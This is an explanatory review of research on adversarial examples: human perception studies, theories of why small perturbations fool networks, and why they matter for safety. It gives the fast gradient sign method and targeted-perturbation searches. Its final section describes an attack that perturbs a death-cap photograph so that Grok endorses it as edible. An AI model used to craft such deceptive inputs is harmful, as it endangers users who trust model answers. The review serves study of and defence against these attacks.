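| 2 | 389 | A cat, perturbed to look more or less like a cat to networks | Which looks more cat-like? | 3–5 points |
| 3 | 396 | An omelette perturbed towards "cat", and one with the mirror image of that perturbation | Which looks more cat-like? | 5–7 points |
| 4 | 389 | An omelette perturbed towards "cat", and one perturbed towards "truck" | Which looks more cat-like? (or truck-like, in other blocks) | 5–7 points |

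The last column gives 95 percent confidence intervals for the average over all four perturbation sizes. The bias grew with the size of the perturbation, but it was statistically reliable even at two grey levels.

The results of Experiments 2 and 3 could each have a less interesting explanation. A perturbation could make a cat look more cat-like just by sharpening the photograph. The mirrored perturbation in Experiment 3 is the same size as the original but may be less visible, so people might be picking the more distorted picture. The perturbed images did look more distorted than their mirrored controls, but a further test indicated that this was not why people chose them.

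Experiment 4 is the most convincing, because its participants saw the same pair of pictures under both questions. Their choice depended on whether the question was about cats or trucks, which wouldn't have happened if they had always preferred the sharper or noisier version. But asking which of two omelettes looks more like a cat is odd, and people may have interpreted the question in different ways. The researchers also told participants that their answers would be compared with a machine's, which may have encouraged some to guess what a machine would see.

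### How much does a small bias show?

At two grey levels in Experiment 4, people chose the picture that the perturbation favoured on 52 percent of trials. A network that had played no part in making the perturbations did so on 85.3 percent. Suppose that the perturbation decides the answer on a share s of trials and that the person or network guesses on the rest. The favoured picture then wins at a rate of

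0.5 + s/2

This makes s about 4 percent for people and about 71 percent for the network. The human figure may be slightly too low, because people who aren't paying attention also answer at random.

So the third claim, that perturbations have no effect on what people report, is false for these images. A perturbation that looks like noise contains some information about the class it was built to imitate, and people can use a little of that information when nothing else helps them choose. The experiment measures a preference between two images of omelettes, so it doesn't show that anyone mistook an omelette for a cat. People would presumably have called both images omelettes.

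The result also doesn't apply to every adversarial example. Veerabadran and colleagues searched for perturbations that worked on six networks at once and kept working when the picture was rotated by up to 30 degrees, shifted or resized. Elsayed and colleagues had noticed that such perturbations tend to look more meaningful to people. In one demonstration, a cat perturbed towards "dog" looked less dog-like as they reduced the number of networks from ten to one. Veerabadran and colleagues also ran a version of Experiment 4 with perturbations made from only two networks of the same type, and people chose the favoured picture on just 51.5 or 52.5 percent of trials, depending on the type. A perturbation tuned to a single network, like the panda's, might have no effect on people.

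It is still uncertain why people and networks respond to some of the same information. That last test used convolutional networks, like AlexNet, and self-attention networks, which can compare distant parts of an image directly. When people saw one perturbation from each type, they more often chose the self-attention version as more like the target. Those perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to choose the version with more edges, though the correlation was weak (0.16). Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. They doubt that similar structure explains this shared sensitivity, because self-attention networks resemble the visual system less than convolutional ones do.

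This weak effect is also poor evidence that people are robust. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why people with unlimited time usually resist these images. Feedback in the brain may correct the mistakes, or people may be as easy to fool as networks, but with different perturbations that a search on networks would not find. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody has been able to search directly for perturbations that fool the brain.

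Both groups of researchers worry that altered images might be used to manipulate people, for example by making a politician seem more or less trustworthy in a photograph. Neither group tested this, and making a picture seem slightly more cat-like is weak evidence that it would work.

### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone tested whether people can work out how a network labels an adversarial image. They told participants that a machine had given surprising labels to some pictures and asked them to guess those labels. Five of the eight experiments used images of static and of repeating patterns that Nguyen and colleagues had evolved to get confident labels from networks. In the first experiment, people chose between the machine's label and a random one from the same set, and picked the machine's label 74 percent of the time.

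They reported most of their later results as the share of participants who did better than chance, which was between 81 and 91 percent. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) used the same data to calculate how often people agreed with the machine.

| Pictures and choice | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
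| Patterns: machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Patterns: machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Patterns: machine's label among 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Patterns: "What is this?", with 48 labels | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Static: match a label to one of eight pictures | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Perturbed digits: choose among the nine other digits | 89% | 16% | 11.1% |
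| Photographs with a small visible patch of noise | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Computer-drawn objects with an altered texture | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two middle columns can differ so much because a participant needs very few matches to beat chance. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, guessing gives one match on average. Zhou and Firestone counted anyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the machine, along with half of those who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45 percent of blindfolded participants would have counted as agreeing under this rule. Of the 335 real participants in the two 48-label experiments, none matched the machine on as many as half the pictures. The 88 and 90 percent figures are good evidence that people do better than guessing, but weak evidence of how much better.

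Dujmović and colleagues then tested what the agreement depended on, using ten of the patterns and offering four labels for each. When the three alternatives were random, people chose the network's label 49.8 percent of the time, about twice the chance rate of 25 percent. Agreement fell to 28.5 percent when the researchers picked alternatives that shared some visible feature with the pattern. For example, the network was more than 99 percent confident that a pattern containing a bright orange curve was a volcano. People had little reason to prefer "volcano" when the other labels were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", because the curve helped them rule out unrelated labels but didn't identify a single class.

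The results also depended on which pictures people saw. Nguyen and colleagues had made several patterns for each class, and the network was equally confident about all of them. People chose the network's label well above chance for the patterns that looked most like the class, and below chance for those that looked least like it. With new images of static made to fool two ImageNet networks, people did no better than chance on any picture.

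The low score doesn't mean that the true level of agreement is close to zero, because Dujmović and colleagues chose the competing labels by eye to be hard to tell apart, which made a low score likely. Hand-picked labels make the task unusually hard, while random labels make it easier than the network's task of choosing among 1,000. Zhou and Firestone had tried to avoid easy guesses by using the network's second choice as the alternative, and people still preferred its first choice 61.6 percent of the time. Dujmović and colleagues reply that when a network assigns 99 percent confidence to its first choice, its second choice need not be the most tempting alternative for a person.

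The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zhou and Firestone accept that people probably did not recognise most of the objects the way they recognise a real bagel. They compare the patterns to a cloud that looks like a dog without seeming to be one. A classifier cannot make this distinction, because it has to pick a label. On this reading, people and networks may respond to some of the same colours and shapes, but only the network identifies an object from them.

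Zhou and Firestone also conjecture that if an attack produces visible noise and transfers well between accurate systems, people will tend to see a resemblance to the target class. Dujmović and colleagues tested something close to this with 20 patterns that had each fooled at least nine of ten networks. People again did well at picking the networks' label when it was set against random labels, but did worse than chance when it was set against competing ones. Evidently, networks can agree on a label that people don't think fits best.

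Few of these pictures were photographs with slight changes all over. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could see a gibbon in the panda picture, even in a forced choice, and suggested that limited eyesight might be the reason. Results four years later with perturbations of two grey levels weaken that doubt for perturbations built to transfer, though participants did not have to pick the target from a long list.

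### Do robust networks sort pictures as people do?

People and networks can be sensitive to the same patterns without having the same boundaries between classes. In November 2026, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, using four ImageNet networks trained to withstand changes of up to 4/255. Earlier studies had found that images optimised to control such networks also affect people, and Reznik and colleagues argue that a partial overlap between people and networks would be enough to produce that effect.

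They used an image generator to make 1,008 new pictures that two of the networks classified differently. For example, one network might be confident that a picture showed a lion, and the other that it showed a golden retriever. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each picture. The majority answer of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86 percent of the time, while the networks predicted it 48.6 to 51.3 percent of the time.

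The networks' average had to be 50 percent, because the two networks always gave opposite answers and any label a person chose matched only one of them. The result is therefore not as bad for the networks as it sounds. The experiment does show that none of the four networks was clearly closer to people than the others, and that people mostly agreed with each other about pictures on which the networks were split.

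A fairer comparison uses 17 other robust networks that Reznik and colleagues had not used to make the pictures. These networks agreed with individual participants 67.3 percent of the time on average, which is well above chance, but participants agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. The pictures came from a search for disagreements between robust networks, so agreement on ordinary photographs could be much higher.

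## Why do such small changes alter a network's answer?

When Szegedy and colleagues reported adversarial examples in 2013, many people suspected that deep networks were so nonlinear that they gave erratic answers for images that fell between the training images. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the networks were instead too linear. Other researchers have since looked for the cause in the training images, in the way networks store what they learn, and in how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to each class.

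### Many small changes that add up

Like the early spam filters, a linear classifier adds up its input values, each multiplied by a weight. For an image x and weights w, the score is w · x, and a perturbation δ shifts it by w · δ. If no value may change by more than ε, the largest shift comes from moving every value by exactly ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative:

δ = ε · sign(w)

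w · δ = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁

If the input has n values and the weights have an average size of m, the score shifts by εmn. Each value changes by only ε, but the shift grows with n.

Suppose a linear classifier for ImageNet pictures has weights with an average size of 0.01, and an attacker changes each of a picture's 150,528 values by one grey level, or 1/255, in the direction that lowers the score. The score falls by 150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 5.9. If the score is the natural logarithm of the odds on the correct label, a fall from 4.6 to −1.3 reduces the classifier's confidence in that label from 99 percent to 21 percent. Random changes of one grey level mostly cancel out, and if all the weights are the same size, these changes typically shift the score by only (0.01/255) × √150,528, or about 0.015.

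A deep network is not a single weighted sum, but it may be close to one over short distances. Many networks set negative numbers to zero and pass positive ones on unchanged, so they consist of linear pieces. Designers prefer such units because they are easy to train. If the loss is nearly linear around an image, its gradient plays the part of the weights, and the best perturbation is

δ = ε · sign(∇x L(θ, x, y))

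The fast gradient sign method finds the worst possible perturbation for a linear classifier with two classes. It is only an approximation for a network, so its success there is a test of the linear explanation. In the panda example, an effect that adds up over 150,528 values could explain how changing each by one grey level made GoogLeNet so confident in the answer "gibbon".

Across the MNIST test set, the method with a budget of 0.25 also caused errors on 99.9 percent of digits in a linear classifier and 89.4 percent in a deep network. That budget is about 64 grey levels, which Goodfellow and colleagues justify by noting that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank. When they moved one digit steadily along the chosen direction, the network's scores changed almost linearly, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range. This is hard to reconcile with the tiny pockets that Szegedy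 and colleagues had suggested.

The linear explanation also accounts for transfer. A perturbation can fool a second network if it points partly in the direction of that network's gradient and is long enough. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier for that task, and so share many of its sensitive directions.

They tested this with perturbed digits made for a deep network. When a linear classifier and the deep network both misclassified a digit, they gave the same wrong label 84.6 percent of the time. For a radial basis function (RBF) network, whose confidence fades with distance from a stored pattern, the figure was 54.3 percent. Random guessing among the nine wrong labels would give 11 percent. The difference supports the proposal, but even the RBF network matched the deep network about half the time, perhaps because some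 digits, such as 4 and 9, are easy to confuse.

Linearity doesn't fully explain adversarial examples. The expression εmn grows with n only if the weights don't shrink. When Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST digits by repeating pixels, for example, n grew, but proportionally smaller weights would give the same scores and the same largest shift. Whether a small change can alter the answer depends on how large ε‖w‖₁ is compared with the scores of natural images, and linearity alone doesn't explain why training makes it so large. Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin offered an answer in 2016, arguing that the boundary between classes can tilt along directions in which natural images hardly vary, until it lies close to the images.

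Salvatore and colleagues add that searches with many steps work better than a single step, so the slopes must change within the allowed perturbation size. A network made of linear pieces also need not be fragile. Adversarial training cut the same kind of deep network's error under the single-step attack from 89.4 to 17.9 percent, while training on random noise of the same size left it between 86 and 91 percent. The RBF network's confidence on its mistakes averaged just 1.2 percent, but it still mislabelled 55.4 percent of the perturbed digits, and Goodfellow and colleagues could not train deeper models of this kind to fit the data well.

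### Patterns that people do not use

Suppose cat photographs contain a faint texture with a strength of one grey level, and dog photographs contain its negative. People would never notice the texture. A network that adds it up over thousands of pixels could use it to tell cats from dogs, and a change of two grey levels would turn the cat texture into the dog texture.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that ordinary image collections are full of such patterns. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

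average of y · f(x) > 0

and robustly useful if this stays true after an attacker changes each image in the worst way allowed:

average of the smallest y · f(x + δ) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful. Ordinary training makes no distinction between the two kinds, because both reduce the loss.

Their main experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain real information about the class the network mistakes the image for. For each training image, they chose a different class, perturbed the image until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and stored the result with the new label. To a person, the images look mislabelled, with a picture that is plainly a cat marked "deer". They then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on clean, correctly labelled ones.

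| Training images | Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on clean ImageNet (reduced set of classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class, labelled with that class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards a class fixed by the original label, labelled with that class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the stricter test. In one version, every cat picture is labeled "deer" and every deer picture "dog". A network that had learned from the visible animals would call a clean deer a dog, and its accuracy would be close to zero. The networks did much better, so they must have learned something from the perturbations that also holds for clean deer. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both CIFAR-10 versions and got accuracies of 62.0 and 33.4 percent.

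On this view, adversarial examples transfer because different networks learn the same fragile features from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the collection with fixed labels. Adversarial examples made for the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from that collection.

They also tried to remove the fragile features. Starting from unrelated images, they adjusted the pixels until an adversarially trained network computed the same inner values as it did for a real training image. A network trained in the ordinary way on the resulting images was partly robust, but mainly to small changes. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, such a network had a robust accuracy of 42.2 percent at a budget of 3/255 but only 2.0 percent at 8/255, compared with 61.6 percent at 8/255 for the adversarially trained network. Crawford and colleagues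 found that the new network still used fragile features, even though its training images were meant to lack them. This fits a suggestion in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) that many fragile features are entangled with robust ones.

### What the replies to Ilyas and colleagues found

The online journal *Distill* published several replies in August 2019, with answers from the original team. In the version with random labels, a perturbation might slightly strengthen a visible feature of the new class, and a network could learn from that. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect by training a linear classifier on ten provably robust features. Its accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 23.5 percent, so visible features explain part of the result. (Goh compares this with 88 percent, which seems to be the ImageNet figure; the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3 percent.)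 On the version with fixed labels, the same method reached only 6.8 percent, below the 10 percent expected from guessing, so visible features don't explain that version.

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, doubted that the perturbations mattered. Wallace stopped training a CIFAR-10 network early, at 63.1 percent test accuracy, and used it to label the training images. Wallace then trained a new network on only the 18,768 unperturbed images that the first had mislabelled, keeping the wrong labels. The new network was 49.7 percent accurate on clean test images. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels carry information about what the first network learned. For example, if the first network has learned to associate green backgrounds with frogs, it will mislabel a horse on grass as a frog, and the second network can learn the association from that label.

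In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept this description and say it supports their view. A second network can learn to classify clean images from the first network's mistakes only if those mistakes involve features that are useful on clean images.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that not all adversarial examples contain such features. For an image x with correct label y, Nakkiran searched for a perturbation that would make a network f answer t while ten retrained copies of it, f₁ to f₁₀, kept the correct answer:

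minimise L(f, x + δ, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x + δ, y)

| CIFAR-10, L∞ budget of 8/255 | Usual search | Nakkiran's search |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the network it targets | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Fools a newly trained network in the same way | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| Clean accuracy after training on the perturbed images with wrong labels | 23.7% | 2.5% |

These perturbations fool one network, but a second network trained on them learns nothing about the target class. Engstrom and colleagues point out that this also weakens Wallace's explanation, because the labels on these examples come from a trained network too.

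The result in the middle column fits the argument of Ilyas and colleagues less well. The network trained on the usual perturbations scored 23.7 percent when graded by the correct labels, but 40.4 percent when graded by the shifted labels of the visible objects, so it had learned more from the visible objects than from the fragile features. With a larger L2 limit on the perturbations, the order reversed, with 33.2 percent by the correct labels and 27.3 percent by the shifted ones. Which kind of feature a network relies on more therefore depends on how researchers make the perturbations.

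Nakkiran also built a task in which the data contain no fragile pattern. The network has to tell nearly black images from nearly white ones, and 10 percent of the training labels are wrong. A simple linear classifier withstands changes of 0.9 to every pixel, but a deep network trained until it had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer on almost every test image after changes of just 0.01. The network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the images, so overfitting alone caused the fragility in this task.

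Engstrom and colleagues respond that they never meant to rule out such "bugs". They claim that fixing every bug would still leave networks that rely on fragile but useful features. This claim is weaker than their original title suggests, and the experiments support it.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as a feature. In a second reply, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh showed that adding a useless, fragile signal to a robust one produces a "useful, non-robust" feature under the formal definition. Nakkiran calls the definition vacuous for similar reasons. Ilyas and colleagues answer that networks trained on the fixed labels would have failed if their perturbations had changed only the useless part.

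In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues ask whether these features are useful for anything besides predicting labels. They used methods that learn without labels to train networks on images containing only fragile features, and checked how well a simple classifier could use what the networks had learned. On a small version of ImageNet, ordinary labelled training on these images achieved 64.5 percent of the performance of training on natural images, while two of the methods without labels achieved 14.1 and 7.4 percent. Li and colleagues therefore call the features shortcuts. However, they had extracted the features from a network trained with labels, which probably favoured labelled training. Even if the features are useful only for predicting labels, that is enough to make a classifier fragile.

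Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) provide more direct evidence that fragile features matter. In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, they reversed adversarial training to make face-recognition networks rely on these features. The networks were more accurate than those with competing privacy defences, but they were easier to fool.

### Features that share directions

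Many researchers think a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of a layer's output, which has one dimension for each number the layer computes. A layer that computes 20 numbers has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other, so if a network stores 100 features there, some of their directions must overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

Write aᵢ for the strength of feature i and vᵢ for its direction, with length 1. The layer's output is h = Σ aᵢvᵢ. When the network reads feature j, it gets

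vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over every i other than j

The sum is interference from the other features. It is usually small because a natural image contains only a few of the features a network can represent, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 50 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1 and the attacker raises each one by 0.1, the network's reading of feature j rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5, even though feature j isn't in the image. The linear explanation uses the same arithmetic, with pixels instead of features.

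*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced this explanation with small artificial networks, which became easier to fool as they stored more features per dimension. Its claims about how much superposition matters in real networks were tentative. Gorton and Lewis (2025) went further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Their toy networks had to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. When each feature appeared in fewer inputs, the networks stored more features on top of one another, and small perturbations caused larger reconstruction errors. Adversarial training reduced the number of features per dimension, and in one comparison the ordinary network had about twice as much overlap as the adversarially trained one.

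Nobody knows the full list of features in a real network, so Gorton and Lewis measured superposition indirectly, using sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to rebuild a layer's output from a few directions chosen from a long list. Gorton and Lewis trained autoencoders on several versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer ImageNet network, and found that the outputs of the more robust versions were easier to rebuild. They take this as a sign of less superposition. But the result also fits the explanation from Ilyas and colleagues, because a network that had stopped using fragile features would also have less to store, so it doesn't favour either explanation.

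A second measurement has a similar problem. In ResNet18's last stage, clean images activated an average of 126 of the autoencoder's features, and images perturbed in many steps activated 351. This increase fits an attack that exploits interference. But images perturbed in a single step activated only 128, so single-step attacks don't seem to work by activating many extra features, at least in this stage.

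Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, studied a classifier in which overlap can be calculated exactly. Each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence in total. The researchers could therefore work out the correct label of any perturbed input and count only real mistakes. A matrix E compresses the input into a few numbers, and the network reads class k along a direction wₖ. The perturbation that most favours class k over class j is proportional to

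Eᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

Projected gradient descent found perturbations close to the one the formula gives, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. This is an easy test to pass, because the network is linear and the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores.

When the compressed layer in these classifiers had as many numbers as there were classes, 1,000 attempts found no adversarial examples, because any change that altered the answer also altered the correct label. With a smaller layer, whether an attack transferred from one network to another depended on which kinds of evidence tended to occur together in the training data. When these kinds were unrelated, separately trained networks arranged their features differently and 5 percent of attacks transferred, compared with 98 percent when a strong pattern in the data forced similar arrangements.

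Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. If overlap matters, a perturbation that changes the answer from truck to car should also change the scores of unrelated classes in a predictable way. When the layer had only two numbers to represent the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.89, but the network was only 58.7 percent accurate on clean images. With ten numbers, accuracy rose to 89.3 percent and the correlation fell to 0.16, but attacks still succeeded. The researchers therefore conclude that overlap between the classes is enough to cause adversarial examples but not necessary for them. Overlap in earlier layers may still matter, but they did not measure it in these experiments.

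### How many images does a network call a cat?

Salvatore and colleagues start from the full range of inputs to which a network gives the same confident label. For a class c and images with D values between 0 and 1, they define the network's perceptual manifold as

PM(c) = { x ∈ [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

where p(c | x) is the network's confidence in c. To collect samples, they start with random static and follow the gradient until the network is more than 90 percent confident in the class.

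They measure the spread of these samples with the participation ratio,

(Σ λᵢ)² / Σ λᵢ²

where the λᵢ are the variances along the main directions of the sample. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in others, the ratio is 10. A standard CIFAR-10 network gave ratios of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Natural images of a class gave about 10, or about 20 by another method based on distances between neighbouring samples. The gap on ImageNet was larger still, with more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions for a standard network and about 20 for natural images. Nearly all the images that these networks confidently call a cat look like static to people.

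The proposed explanation is that a set spread over so much of image space passes close to every picture, including pictures of dogs. To show how distance depends on dimension, Salvatore and colleagues replace the set with an ellipsoid that extends in d of the D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to it is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term comes from the dimensions in which the ellipsoid has no width. In each of those, the squared difference between two random values averages 1/6. The second term is the distance still left in the other dimensions if the ellipsoid doesn't reach far enough.

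For CIFAR-10 and d = 20, the first term is 3,052/6, or about 509, and the second is zero for the radii they use, so the distance is about 22.6. For an ellipsoid that extends in every dimension, they give a squared distance of about 50, or a distance of 7.1. (The formula gives about 11 for the squared distance, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.) The set gets closer as its dimension rises, so the toy model explains the direction of the effect, but it doesn't explain the size, because 7.1 is still four times the largest L2 change that a budget of 8/255 allows.

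The main evidence comes from 18 CIFAR-10 networks that differ in robustness. The more robust networks had perceptual manifolds with lower participation ratios, and random images were further from those manifolds. In the most robust networks, the ratio was about 250, still about 25 times that of natural images. Samples from a few of the narrowest classes in these networks looked like horses, dogs or deer.

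### Does the correlation establish a cause?

The 18 networks differ in many ways besides the spread of their perceptual manifolds. Adversarial training could make a network robust and narrow these sets as a side effect. Networks also seem able to become much more robust without shrinking all of these sets. One with 43.21 percent robust accuracy had a participation ratio of 3,016 for "frog", barely below that of networks with no robustness.

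Part of the correlation comes from the sampling method. If a network is easy to fool, the search needs to change the static only slightly before the network classifies it as a cat with high confidence. The samples are then almost the same as the starting static, which varies in every dimension, so the participation ratio has to be high. In a robust network, the search must change the static more, so less of the original remains. The participation ratio and the distance to the set therefore both partly measure how easy the network is to fool.

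The 90 percent threshold is also harder for robust networks to reach. Standard networks often exceed 95 percent confidence on ordinary test images, while robust ones average only 60 to 70 percent on those they label correctly. A robust network's set therefore contains only unusually convincing images, which may make the set narrower.

Strictly speaking, each of these sets has all 3,072 dimensions, in both robust and ordinary networks. A network's confidence changes continuously, so every image in a set has a small region around it that also belongs to the set. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly the samples spread across those dimensions.

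To test whether narrower perceptual manifolds make networks robust, researchers could train networks to have them without showing the networks any adversarial examples, and then measure robust accuracy. Salvatore and colleagues suggest reducing the manifolds' dimension as a goal for training, but they did not run this experiment. Until someone does, their measurements are better evidence of how ordinary and robust networks differ than of what causes the difference in robustness.

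### Which explanations can be true together?

Most of these explanations can be true at once. A classifier could learn a faint texture because it predicts the label, store it in a direction that overlaps with those of other features, and add up thousands of tiny changes to it. The images it confidently assigned to the class would then include many that look like static. Linearity describes how small changes add up, fragile features and superposition are two possible reasons why a network is sensitive to particular changes, and the perceptual manifold describes the result.

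Nakkiran's perturbations are harder to fit into this explanation because they work on one network but not on its retrained copies. Crawford and colleagues measured how often ordinary attacks behave this way. They trained four more copies of a CIFAR-10 network from different random starting points and checked how much a successful attack on the original changed the copies' average output. They compared this change with the usual difference in output between clean images of the two classes. The table gives the share of successful attacks that changed the average output by less than 5 percent of that difference.

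| Budget (L∞) | Ordinary training | Sharpness-aware training |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 51.4% | 9.2% |
| 3/255 | 32.3% | 8.0% |
| 5/255 | 10.4% | 1.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.1% | 0.0% |

About half of the successful attacks at one grey level thus worked on only one network, but almost none did at the usual budget of eight. Sharpness-aware training, which favours networks whose loss stays low when their parameters change slightly, removed most of these single-network attacks. The perturbation needed to change the copies' answers too averaged 0.013 in L∞ with or without it. Adversarial training raised that average to 0.051. So there seem to be at least two weaknesses, and a method can reduce one without reducing the other.

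The fragile-features and superposition explanations are harder to tell apart. Both predict that attacks will transfer, that adversarial training will help and that a network can learn from wrongly labelled perturbed images. They differ on where the fragility comes from. According to Ilyas and colleagues, some patterns are fragile because a small change to the image reverses them, however the network stores them. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on which directions it overlaps with.

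An experiment could test this by training two networks on the same images so that they use the same features and differ only in how much those features overlap. If the network with less overlap needed much larger perturbations to fool it, superposition would be a separate cause. If perturbations of the same size fooled both, the fragility would lie in the patterns themselves. In 2025, Gorton and Lewis could vary the overlap in toy networks but had no way to do so in a real one.

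## Why do adversarial examples matter for safety?

In a 2017 post, OpenAI called adversarial examples "a concrete problem in AI safety" that researchers could work on in the short term. It said they matter because attackers might use them to cause real harm, and because they show that even simple systems can behave in ways their designers did not intend.

The post's main example of harm was that someone could put stickers or paint on a stop sign to make a self-driving car's software classify it as a yield sign. The post also described game-playing programs that had learned by trial and error. Changes too subtle for a person to notice made one of them move its Pong paddle down instead of up.

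Adversarial examples matter even when there is no attacker, because they show that a system can behave in ways its designers didn't intend. Discussions of AI safety often concern how to make systems much more intelligent than people do what their designers want. Nobody could experiment on such systems in 2017, but researchers could train an image classifier and look for inputs on which it failed. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues noted that a classifier that beats people on ordinary images may do no better than random guessing on perturbed ones, "far below the accuracy of even the most uninformed human". They took this as a sign that machines and people make decisions in fundamentally different ways, and they treated robustness as a measure of progress separate from ordinary accuracy.

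### Knocking over the stop sign

In a 2018 paper, Gilmer and colleagues doubted that real attackers would bother with tiny perturbations. (Goodfellow co-wrote both this paper and OpenAI's post.) They went through the threats mentioned in papers on defences and asked whether an attacker could achieve the same goal more easily in another way. They thought the answer was obviously yes for the stop sign.

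Ivan Evtimov and colleagues had by then altered physical stop signs to fool a network. *When Images Fool AI Models*, a news article in Communications of the ACM, still lists a stop sign with black and white stickers among the best-known adversarial examples. Gilmer and colleagues call Evtimov's signs "far from subtle" and say the changes are small only when measured by the number of pixels affected. An attacker willing to use visible stickers could also cover the sign with a picture of another sign, put a bag over it or knock it over. Knocking it over requires no machine learning expertise and works in any light and from any angle, while a subtle perturbation requires that expertise and may not transfer to the car's software.

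Self-driving cars already have to cope with signs that are missing because the wind blew them over, and with pedestrians whose T-shirts have road signs printed on them. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubt that a classifier would improve a car if it resisted tiny perturbations but misread more unaltered signs.

This argument shows that attackers have easier options, but a subtle change may still have advantages. Someone will probably report a fallen sign, but cars might misread a slightly altered one for weeks. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack can last longer and be easier to deny. They reply that attackers don't depend on these benefits, since they can still make a visible change if they can't make an invisible one.

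Their other cases have similar problems:

- A driver might alter a licence plate so that traffic cameras misread it. People can review the photographs, though, so a misread plate would only attract their attention. Fake mud, or a spray that makes the plate overexposed in photographs, would hide it from the reviewers too.
- A forger might alter a cheque so that a machine reads a larger amount. A bank teller who compared the image with the transaction would notice the difference, which makes ordinary forgery more attractive.
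- An intruder might wear glasses designed to fool face recognition at a guarded entrance. A good mask would fool the guard as well.

In all three cases, a person may check the machine's answer, so the attacker does better with a method that fools both the person and the machine. The attacker has little reason to be subtle if nobody checks.

Companies did not seem worried. *Ares* (2022), a paper on simulating attackers and defenders, cites a survey in which most organisations knew about adversarial examples but said the subject "looks futuristic". They also lacked the tools to study such attacks, so their answers don't show that they had examined the risk and found it small.

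Goodfellow's co-authors argued that a defence makes a system less secure if it causes more errors on ordinary images, because an attacker can submit ordinary images until the system gets one wrong. Goodfellow disagreed on this point. He thought the number of errors mattered less than whether attackers could find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models.

### When people rely on the model's answer

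Eight years later, in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues at ETH Zurich described a threat in which it matters whether people notice the change. They agree that adversarial examples had mostly been a "theoretical curiosity", but argue that this changed when people began to treat vision-language models as authorities. Anyone can check an ordinary classifier's label by looking at the picture, but people ask vision-language models about things they can't judge for themselves, such as whether a news photograph is genuine or a mushroom is safe to eat.

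In one of their tests, a user recommends wild mushrooms for soup and posts a photograph of a death cap, one of the most poisonous species. The researchers had perturbed the photograph so that a model would mistake it for an edible oyster mushroom. Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, confirmed the recommendation when another user asked it to.

The attacker here has no simpler alternative like knocking over the sign. An obvious alteration would make readers suspicious, and a photograph of a real oyster mushroom would lead them to the right species. The attack causes harm only if people see a death cap in the picture and the model answers as if it were something else.

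Zhang and colleagues therefore require two things of a successful attack. The model's answer must serve the attacker's purpose, and the conversation, including the picture, must look to an observer like a reference conversation the attacker has chosen. They call the second requirement the observer constraint. The observer is usually an ordinary user, and the reference is a harmless conversation about an unaltered picture. They call the attack "AI authority laundering" because a false claim gains credibility by coming from a trusted model.

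An adversarial image can make a model give a wrong answer even when the model is honest and obedient. The model answers helpfully, but its image-processing layers have encoded the image's content incorrectly. Training a model to refuse harmful requests is therefore no defence.

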